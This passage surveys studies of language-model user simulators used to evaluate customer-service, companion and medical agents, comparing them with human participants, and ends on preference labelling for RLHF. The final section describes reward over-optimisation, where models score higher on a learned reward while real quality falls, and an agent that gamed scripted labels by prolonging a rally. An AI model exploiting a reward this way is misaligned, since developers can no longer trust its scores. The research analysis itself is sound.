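The agent succeeded less often with each of the four models given extra training to imitate people than it did with real people, but this doesn't mean the models were realistically difficult customers. The researchers think these models struggled to follow complicated instructions, which would make the agent's task harder. For example, an agent is unlikely to return the right item if the simulated customer loses track of what to return. UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The researchers also cite the four models' low overall scores for resembling people,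 though this is weaker evidence for CoSER-8B, which scored higher than 13 of the 27 general-purpose models.

Human participants could also lose track, because they had to pick names, numbers and conditions out of a script about someone else's problem. If a participant forgot a condition and the agent therefore made the wrong change, τ-bench counted a failure, so some of the 14-point gap may come from people misreading the script. Real customers know what they bought and care whether they get their money back, so they might be more reliable about the facts but less patient. The agent could do better or worse with them than with paid role-players. Most participants also spoke English as their main language, and people from other backgrounds may complain or ask for help differently. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a concurrent study of the retail tasks, examines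 such differences between speakers.

Faults in τ-bench also affect the success rates. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, or about 16% of all 165. The tasks it passes include requests that the agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, where the correct result is an unchanged database. On such a task, the agent can pass because the customer gives up after one message. People and simulators faced the same tasks, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate alone, but it could still be skewed if one gives up more readily than the other.

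The human rate also depends a little on the benchmark version. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused the human conversations but left out tasks that a later version had dropped. It reported a human success rate of 61% on the remaining 483 conversations.

### Simulated ratings and people's own verdicts

After each conversation, participants rated the agent on qualities such as efficiency, smoothness and whether they would use it again. The simulator models answered the same survey. Xuhui Zhou et al. looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale, or 55% of the scale's range. Its overall score was higher than people's by 18% of the scale. But it rated the agent slightly lower than people did on whether it had completed the task, by 0.15 points.

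A developer relying on these ratings would greatly overestimate how natural customers found the agent. Part of the gap may come from the participants' chat window, which displayed some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use. Some participants said this made the replies seem verbose.

Participants also often disagreed with τ-bench's scoring. In 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, the participant thought the agent had succeeded. In 33% of those it scored as successes, the participant thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. These figures imply that participants considered at most about 68% of the conversations successful, which is close to τ-bench's 63.6% even though the judgments of individual conversations often differed.

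Neither verdict is fully reliable. A customer can't see the database and may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card, while the benchmark has some wrong answer keys and accepts only one final state. The two verdicts also rest on different definitions of success. When participants reported that the agent had refused their request because of a policy and explained this clearly, τ-bench counted 81% of those conversations as successes. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from customers who didn't get what they wanted because the agent correctly refused.

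People also gave nearly the same ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality whether the benchmark counted a conversation as a success or a failure. So even a simulator that reproduced the human success rate exactly could reveal little about whether customers liked the agent.

### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, Xuhui Zhou et al. combined their measures into a User-Sim Index that runs from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, such as the share of polite messages, they compared the simulator's average $M$ with the human average $H$:

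$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o's 49.0% of polite messages against 15.3% for people gives 100 × 30.6/64.3, or 47.6. Averaging such scores within each of the four kinds of behaviour gives $D_1$ to $D_4$. The index adds two more components, one for success rates and one for survey ratings:

$$\text{index} = \frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-C)+100(1-R)}{6}.$$

Here $C$ is the calibration error, the weighted average gap between success rates with simulated and with real users, and $R$ is the average gap in ratings as a share of the scale. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index of the 31 simulators, and three others:

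| | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Success rates | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.9 | 68.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 | 88.6 | 76.1 | 62.0 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

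Because the index is an average, it can obscure a simulator's particular strengths and weaknesses. DeepSeek matches people's style only about half as closely as people match one another's, but its other scores make up for this. Claude Sonnet 4 and UserLM-8B have the same index but very different faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fourth from last on the index, although it matched the human success rates as closely as one group of people matched another. A researcher who only wanted an accurate success rate would have been wrong to reject it because of its index.

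The formula for individual behaviours ignores direction. A simulator that expresses doubt twice as often as people gets the same score, 66.7, as one that does so half as often, although one might make the agent's job harder and the other easier. The formula also exaggerates differences in rare behaviours. On the 50-task subset, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of messages and GPT-5-mini in 0.0%, which scores zero. Dashes appeared in 1.7% of people's messages and 59% of GPT-5-mini's, a much larger difference that scores higher, at 5.6.

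Because the formula compares averages, it also can't detect when simulated customers differ too little from one another. A simulator whose customers all wrote equally short messages could get full marks for message length if real people's messages had the same average length. Hengguang Zhou et al. later deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator, and measures adapted from this study detected none of them.

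The human ceiling of 97.4 for ratings looks suspiciously high. It would mean that strangers who had separate conversations with the agent gave ratings that differed by only 2.6% of the scale on average. The figure looks more like agreement between group averages than between individuals. If so, the simulators were held to a stricter standard than the people were, and part of their shortfall on ratings comes from how the scores were calculated.

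Newer models weren't reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, compared with 61.7 for the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also tried Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, with five of the simulators as customers. Only GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini swapped places in the ranking, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9. The scores were less stable, with Gemini 2.0 Flash's style score rising from 51.6 to 71.6. No people talked to this second agent, so the researchers could only compare its simulated customers with people who had talked to GPT-5.2.

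### Asking the simulator to be more difficult

An obvious remedy is to prompt the simulator to correct its faults. Xuhui Zhou et al. wrote a persona prompt that instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested it on 25 airline and 25 retail tasks.

| | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
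|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Clarifying questions | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Emotional language | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changes of approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulated customers less polite and slower to give information, as intended. But it also made them express doubt twice as often as people and, although it asked for frustration, halved their emotional language. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Almost all of the drop came from two components. The error-reaction score fell from 73.6 to 50.1, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The fall in the error-reaction score partly reflects how the formula treats rare behaviour, since emotional language declined by only six messages in a thousand.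 The rise in calibration error is harder to dismiss, because success rates moved further from the human ones.

This was one prompt for one model, and a better prompt might work. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) searched for one automatically. Their system used a language model to rewrite a program that generates personas. It tested each version in conversations and kept the versions whose simulated customers most resembled people and covered the range of human behaviour. The starting personas had general traits such as terseness. The search replaced these with specific rules, such as leaving order numbers out of the first message or answering only one question at a time.

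When DeepSeek-V3.1 played the customer, the searched personas raised the average of the four behavioural scores from 57.1 to 74.5, while personas a model wrote on request lowered it to 48.9. Real people scored 93.4. In a blind test on retail conversations, annotators judged the improved simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as they did real people (80.0%) and much more often than the default simulator (46.5%).

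The behavioural scores are weaker evidence than the blind test because the search optimised the same word and pattern counts that those scores are based on. The scores also depend on the agent. DeepSeek with its default prompt had already averaged about 73 on the four behaviours when it talked to GPT-5.2, but it started from 57.1 here, where the agent was Gemma 4 and the human conversations used for comparison were still those with GPT-5.2. A more convincing simulated customer also does not necessarily give a more accurate success rate. Kantharuban and Mueller found that more human-like personas often made agreement on outcomes worse.

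### Making the agent earn information

Companion agents offer emotional support in conversation. A simulated user that confides in anyone is a poor test of them, because an agent can do well just by asking a lot of questions. But a user whose persona prompt makes it guarded may withhold information however well the agent behaves. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) instead made what the user reveals depend on the agent's behaviour.

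Each simulated user has a list of things to reveal, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. One, a woman whose parents keep pressing her to marry, complains about this straight away. She has to feel heard before she admits that she would like a partner, and safe before she talks about the man who left her. She must reach her deepest level of trust before she reveals her fear that nobody will ever want her, and she may never mention it. If one of the deeper subjects comes up too early, she deflects it, for instance with a joke.

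A number from 0 to 4 tracks how much trust the agent has earned. Levels 0 and 1 allow only surface facts, levels 2 and 3 allow feelings, and level 4 allows everything. The agent can't see the number, which changes as follows:

| What the agent does | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
| Accurately names what the user is feeling | Rises to 2 if lower |
| Keeps listening without judging | Rises from 2 to 3 |
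| Stays steady after a painful disclosure | Rises from 3 to 4 |
| Stays warm without adding anything, or rushes to give advice | Stays the same |
| Gives a bland reply | Falls to 1 if higher |
| Lectures the user or touches a known sore point | Falls by 1 |

Lecturing also makes the user more guarded about the subject. Oddly, under these rules a single bland reply at level 4 lowers the user by three levels, while a lecture lowers it by only one. A bland reply at level 1 doesn't lower the level at all, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a defect.

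A program applied these rules while language models wrote the training conversations. Liu and colleagues then trained a simulator model on a mix of these and real conversations. At test time, the simulator plays the user without the program, so it relies on the caution it learned in training and can make mistakes.

To check whether the model had learned the habit, the researchers ran each of 100 personas twice, once with a supportive agent and once with one that lectured. They then subtracted the share of users who revealed more than surface facts to the lecturing agent from the share who did so with the supportive one. In English, the difference was 0.14 for an untrained model and up to 0.68 for a trained one. Most of the learning came from the invented conversations. In a separate comparison in Chinese, training on them alone gave a difference of 0.61, while training on real conversations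 alone gave 0.08. Companion agents in the real conversations had rarely behaved well enough to earn much trust, and only 2.3% of the rated conversations counted as good.

The main ablation tested whether the gate affects a benchmark's results. Liu and colleagues ranked 12 companion agents using the simulator from a published benchmark. When they repeated the run with a different random seed, no agent moved by more than one place. They also trained new simulators with and without written explanations of which gate protected each item. At both model sizes they tried, removing the explanations moved at least one agent three places but did not detectably change any agent's score.

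Liu and colleagues conclude that the gate is essential to the ranking, but I think the experiment shows less than that. The simulators trained without the explanations still learned to withhold information. For the larger model, the difference between supportive and lecturing agents fell only from 0.65 to 0.60, so the ablation removed the written description of the gate but left most of the behaviour in place. Even with the full explanations, the smaller simulator placed one agent five places from its published rank, a larger shift than removing the explanations caused. A single repeat run is also a weak estimate of chance variation, especially since it leaves out the randomness of training a new model.

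Prompting GPT-5.1 to play the user kept the agents in nearly the same order, with none moving more than two places, but raised all 12 scores, by about 0.52 points on the benchmark's scale. The simulated user also revealed the deepest material much more often. This resembles the easy customers in τ-bench, and anyone who checked only the ranking would have missed it.

None of these comparisons shows which ranking real users would produce, because the published ranking also came from a simulator. The evidence that people follow such a gate is mixed. In 999 real conversations, people tended to reveal deeper material after the agent passed a gate, but passing more gates did not reliably predict how deep they eventually went. Five members of the project team could often tell a real user's next message from a simulated one, though they mistook the simulated message for the real one 37.8% of the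 time. Liu and colleagues only sketch how the gate might work in other fields. A customer-service version would probably need simpler rules, since a customer usually holds back an order number because nobody has asked for it, not for lack of trust.

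## How success rates shift with the simulator, the task and the speaker

An agent's success rate depends partly on which model plays the user. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu kept one agent, GPT-5.5, and had seven models play the user in the same 375 tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench's airline, retail and telecom domains and from a newer banking domain. The agent's success rate, averaged over the four domains, ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator.

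| Simulated user | Fidelity score | Success, four domains | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.864 | 79.6% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.778 | 78.4% | 88.0% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.612 | 77.9% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemma-31B | 0.845 | 73.7% | 84.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemma-26B | 0.759 | 72.0% | 88.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.752 | 72.0% | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.599 | 64.4% | 64.0% | 58.8% |

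Without GPT-5.4-mini, that 15-point range shrinks to 7.6 points across the other six simulators. Each simulator attempted each task only once, so even six identical simulators would probably have differed by about 5 points from best to worst. The retail results are harder to attribute to chance, because they range from 71.9% to 88.6% even without GPT-5.4-mini. In banking, the agent succeeded in 41% to 46% of tasks whichever simulator played the customer, perhaps because most of its failures had nothing to do with the conversation.

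### Success that hides a simulator's mistakes

The fidelity score in the table measures how well the simulated user followed its own instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 read the private instructions for each task and wrote four to eight pass-or-fail criteria, each tied to a quoted passage. Typical criteria required the user to wait for the agent's questions, invent nothing and keep going until the goal was met. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the criteria. Opus then graded the conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them. If $c_{ij}$ is 1 when conversation $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, the score over $N$ conversations is

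$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j} c_{ij}.$$

A single breach makes the product zero, so the score is the share of conversations in which the simulated user met every criterion. Tasks had 5.7 criteria on average, and a simulator that met each one 97% of the time would score only about 0.84 if its mistakes were independent.

Early disclosure, the most common fault, occurred 480 times. One telecom customer opened by giving his name and phone number, although the agent hadn't yet asked for either. The agent's success rate was only 4.3 points lower on average when early disclosure occurred, and in many combinations of simulator and domain it was higher. Straying from the goal, for instance by stopping too soon or accepting a forbidden outcome, occurred only 134 times, but the success rate was 51.5 points lower when it did.

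Early disclosure did reduce the agent's work. Among successful conversations, the agent made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer disclosed something early. Some of that reduction may come from the tasks, since customers may volunteer more in tasks that need fewer steps anyway. Still, the benchmark gives full marks to a conversation in which the customer did part of the agent's job. The simulated user broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of all successful conversations.

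Developers can't use the success rate to screen simulators. On telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the simulator, but Sonnet's fidelity score was 0.474 and GPT-4.1-mini's was 0.737. Developers can't rely on price either, since Sonnet cost about 18 cents per conversation, roughly ten times as much as Gemma-31B, which followed its instructions more faithfully.

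The score misses some errors. Jain and Sandhu found 54 telecom conversations in which the user failed to carry out a required action on the phone, and 23 of these passed every criterion. The score also doesn't measure realism, since plenty of real customers open with their name and number.

A simulated user that reveals its requirements more slowly doesn't always make the agent's task harder. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as the simulated user. GPT-5.5 spread its requirements over more messages, and sessions with it were often 1.5 to 2 times as long, but the agents' final results were better. GPT-5.5 also inspected the agent's files four to five times as often and gave more detailed criticism, which added work but also helped the agents.

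Success rates also depend on how readily the simulated user accepts help. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), assistants watch what a user is doing and propose ways to help, which the user can accept or reject. When Claude played the user, it accepted 23% to 49% of proposals, depending on the assistant, and success rates ranged from 13% to 26%. When a Qwen model played the user, it accepted 74% to 80%, and success rates ranged from 11% to 44%. The more permissive user raised the highest success rate a lot but not the lowest, presumably because accepting a bad proposal doesn't complete the task.

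### Eighteen tasks in four countries

None of these three comparisons included real users, so they show that the choice of simulator matters but not which simulator is closest to real users. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using τ-bench's retail tasks and GPT-4o as the agent.

The first experiment compared simulators on all 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a spread of almost 9 points. Each figure averages three runs. Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the benchmark and may have been trained on the tasks, so the agent's higher success rate with it doesn't necessarily mean it simulates customers better.

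To choose a smaller set of tasks for the human study, the researchers ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each level. They also removed names and personality hints from the instructions so that nobody would be acting out a character.

Seshadri and colleagues then recruited nine groups of about 40 people each. Six groups were in the United States, three of White speakers of Standard American English and three of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with one group for each of three age bands. The other three groups were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 members. Each participant did four tasks with the GPT-4o agent, two from the harder half and two from the easier half.

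The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with US participants and 50.0% with simulated customers. That small difference is not a measure of how much simulation inflates a retail score, because the study's design fixed the simulated average at 50%. It used equal numbers of tasks with simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Over all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.8% of the time with the same simulator.

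### Calibration error

An overall difference can also be small because large errors cancel. To catch this, Seshadri and colleagues compared success rates within each difficulty level. If $h_i$ is the success rate with people at level $i$, $s_i$ the rate with simulated users and $w_i$ the share of human conversations at that level, then

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|.$$

The absolute value stops an overestimate at one level from cancelling an underestimate at another. Two levels show why this matters. On tasks that the agent had never completed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with them. Giving the two levels equal weight,

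$$\frac{|30.8-0|+|39.0-60|}{2}=\frac{30.8+21.0}{2}=25.9 \text{ points}.$$

The signed errors are +30.8 and −21.0, which average +4.9. Someone who saw only the averages for these six tasks, 34.9% with people and 30% with simulated customers, might think the simulator was fairly accurate.

The calibration error for US participants was 15.1 points across all six levels. If the levels had roughly equal weight, the other four were off by about 10 points on average, so the two levels in the example account for more than half of the total error.

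### How much of the error is chance

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make agents look worse than they are on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. But they used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to set the simulated success rates, which exposes the comparison to regression to the mean. Tasks chosen for an extreme score tend to get a less extreme one next time, whoever plays the customer. A score of zero out of five doesn't mean that the agent can never do the task, since an agent with a true success rate of 45% will still fail five times in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

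For a rough estimate of the effect of regression to the mean, suppose that the tasks' true success rates with simulated customers are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task that succeeded $k$ times in five runs then has an expected true rate of $(k+1)/7$, which is 14% for tasks that never succeeded and 57% for those that succeeded three times. These are fairer figures to compare with the human rates of 30.8% and 39.0% than the observed 0% and 60%. Regression to the mean would account for nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks but only about 3 of the 21 points on the moderate ones.

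Luck in the choice of tasks could explain some of what remains. Each level had only three tasks, so the true average could easily be 10 points away from the expected one. These two levels also had the largest gaps of the six, and the largest of several noisy gaps is usually an overestimate.

If people had been exactly as easy to serve as the simulated customers, this design would still have produced an overall calibration error of around 11 points. About 9 of those points come from regression to the mean, and the rest from chance in which tasks represent each level. The measured error was 15.1 points, so a good part of it may not come from differences between people and simulators.

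When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the wording of the prompt. Under the even-spread assumption, however, about 11 tasks would have moved even if the prompt had stayed the same. Repeating the runs with the original prompt would show the actual number.

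Xuhui Zhou et al. partly avoided the problem by sorting tasks by the agent's success with all 31 of their simulators, so one simulator's unlucky runs could hardly affect a task's level. With that method, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 9.6 points as the customer, compared with 8.1 points between separate groups of people. The agent, tasks and participants also differed from those in the retail study, so the sorting may not explain the whole difference from 15.1 points. But the result suggests that GPT-4o may be a better stand-in for people, at least on average, than the retail study implies.

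### Differences between speakers

The dialect results are more reliable. The 18 tasks and their simulated success rates were the same for every group, so noisy sorting cannot easily explain a difference between groups.

| Age of US participants | Success rate, Standard American English | Success rate, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard American English (points) | Calibration error, AAVE (points) |
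|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The agent's success rate was 11.2 percentage points lower with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained in a regression that controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). In that model, speakers of Standard American English had about 1.8 times the odds of success that AAVE speakers had.

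The agent's success rate with speakers of Standard American English almost exactly matched the simulated average of 50.0%, while its rate with AAVE speakers was 10.6 points below that average. Calibration error is an average of absolute gaps, which can't be smaller than the overall gap, so about half of the AAVE group's error follows directly from its lower success rate. A company that relied on this simulator would have estimated its agent's success rate reasonably well for Standard American English speakers but missed that the agent did much worse with AAVE speakers.

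The difference grew with age, from 8 points among participants under 35 to 12 in the middle band and 19 among those aged 55 and over. The last figure is the least certain because that group had 22 people, but the difference in that age band was still clear in the regression (p = 0.001).

The cause of the difference is unclear. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were White, so the study cannot separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The groups' messages were similar on the measures that Seshadri and colleagues report, averaging 12.4 and 12.6 words, with 19.7% and 19.1% of them polite. But the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item or payment method, in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with Standard American English speakers. Unfamiliar grammar or spelling could have led to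 these mistakes without affecting message length or politeness.

Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with Indian participants, 43.7% with Nigerians and 43.5% with Kenyans, and the calibration errors were 18.9, 17.6 and 15.6 points respectively. The success rate with Indian participants was only 3.8 points below the simulated one, yet their calibration error was as high as that of AAVE speakers in the same age band. The simulator's errors must therefore have partly cancelled out, which again makes the average misleading.

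Seshadri and colleagues tried two changes to the simulator's prompt, and neither helped every group. The first told the simulator whom to play, giving it common names from each country and a home in Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. The second asked it to be less polite, which reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. The researchers re-sorted the tasks after each change, so shifts of this size may be partly noise.

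Simulated customers also gave a different picture of why the agent failed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Developers who studied only the failures with simulated users would spend most of their time on the agent's own mistakes. In the failures with real people, they would find more misunderstandings and forgotten requests, which a good agent might learn to catch. Some of these probably happened because the people had to follow a script.

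### Simulated patients

Misunderstanding can matter even more when the user has to act on the advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. An earlier version circulated as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

Each participant imagined having the symptoms in a written scenario, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to choose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups could consult a language model, which was GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Three doctors had agreed on the right response for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had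 listed the relevant conditions.

When the models were given the full scenario and the questions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming a condition.

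Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They prompted it to play a patient without medical knowledge, consult one of the three models and answer the same two questions. They ran each combination of scenario and model ten times, for 300 conversations in all.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
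| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The simulated patients lost some of the information the models had when working alone, but much less than people did. The transcripts suggest two reasons. People often left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. People also overlooked good advice. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants included one in their answers only about half as often. GPT-4o has a lot of medical knowledge whatever role its prompt assigns, so it can probably pick out the right suggestion more easily than most people.

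The simulated patients also hardly varied. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right response either all ten times or never.

The simulation was no better at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues fitted a line to predict people's scores on each scenario from the simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a response, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

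The slopes for choosing a response are low partly because the simulated patients lack variety. When simulated scores jump between 0% and 100% and human scores stay closer to the middle, the slope has to be well below 1 even if both put the scenarios in the same order. A rank correlation would be a fairer test. This doesn't explain the results for naming conditions, where simulated and human scores showed no sign of a relationship, although ten scenarios per model leave wide margins of error. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions or explain themselves more clearly. Simulated patients could test this only if they forgot symptoms and missed advice as people do.

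### Why studies disagree about inflation

In the medical study, the assistants succeeded clearly more often with simulated users than with real people. In the retail study, the average difference was under 5 points. Xuhui Zhou et al. reported success rates of 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, but the rates were below 63.6% when the simulated customers were models specially trained to imitate people.

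Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, found that simulated customers on τ-bench produced success rates well above or well below the human figure of 63.6%, depending on the model used. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. Its success rate was about 48% with two small Qwen models that had no special training as simulators.

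The type of simulator explains much of this disagreement. Capable assistant models tend to make the agent's task easier than people do, while weaker models can lose track of the script and make it harder. Averaging the success rates from a strong and a weak simulator might match the human rate, but only by coincidence.

Phan and colleagues probably overestimate how much simulated customers inflate success rates. Their human success rate and their human scores for style, information, clarification and error reaction all match those of Xuhui Zhou et al., whose participants talked to a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused those conversations, they compared people using an older agent with simulated customers using a newer one. The three frontier simulators' calibration errors and overall inflation both range from 18.8 to 20.8 points. The two can match only if success rates were higher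 with simulated customers than with people at every difficulty level. Either easier customers or a better agent could produce that pattern.

The choice of participants can also change the conclusion. Seshadri and colleagues' simulated success rate of 50.0% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but 10.6 points too high for AAVE speakers. A study using the same simulated conversations could therefore have reported a lot of inflation or none, depending on which group it recruited.

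Finally, the studies define success differently. In τ-bench, a program checks the shop's records, so a conversation can count as a success even if the customer misreads the agent's last message, as long as the right refund went through. In the medical study, the score depended on what the person wrote down after the conversation, so each overlooked suggestion could lower it. A simulated patient that reads carefully and already knows some medicine therefore had an advantage that a simulated shopper doesn't have.

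## What simulated preference labels hide in experiments on learning from feedback

Developers also train models on a simulated annotator's choices, so its faults can affect those models as well as test scores. If its labels are more consistent than people's, a training method can look safer or more effective than it would be with human feedback.

### From a pair of answers to a trained model

Learning from pairwise preferences usually takes four steps:

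1. A language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. An annotator picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of such choices.
3. Developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, to predict the choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the annotator picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

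   A lead of one point means that A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means 95%.

4. Developers optimise the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

There are several ways to do the last step. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead changes the language model in small steps to raise its scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

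The reward model only estimates what people want. It overrates many of the answers it scores highest, and its errors tend to grow as answers become less like those the annotators compared. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a test in which human evaluators found that a model had improved after 79 steps of PPO but had become much worse by step 158, although its learned reward had risen throughout.

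Developers therefore need to know when to stop optimizing, and they can't tell from the learned reward. A simulation helps with this only if quality peaks at about the same point as it would with human labels.

### Scripted labellers

Before language models could act as annotators, researchers computed simulated preference labels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used choices between video clips one or two seconds long to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. These tasks had a true reward, such as distance walked or points scored, which the researchers hid from the agents. The researchers could use this reward to compare labels from people with labels from a script that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

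On all but one of the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the scripted ones to equally efficient. Human labels worked better for teaching a four-legged robot to walk, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse. They did better on the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge. Each human result came from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

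Scripted labels did not prevent over-optimisation, even though they contained no mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, the labels covered only clips from an untrained player. A Pong player trained on them sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tried to make the script less perfect. They built six simulated teachers, five of which have one human-like weakness or habit each:

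| Teacher | How it labels a pair of clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with better odds for the better clip |
| Mistake | Picks the better clip, then reverses 10% of its choices |
| Skip | Declines to choose if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

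The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly when two clips have similar rewards. It picks the worse clip 38% of the time when the rewards differ by half a point, but only 5% of the time when they differ by three. The mistake teacher errs on 10% of pairs, however large the difference in rewards.

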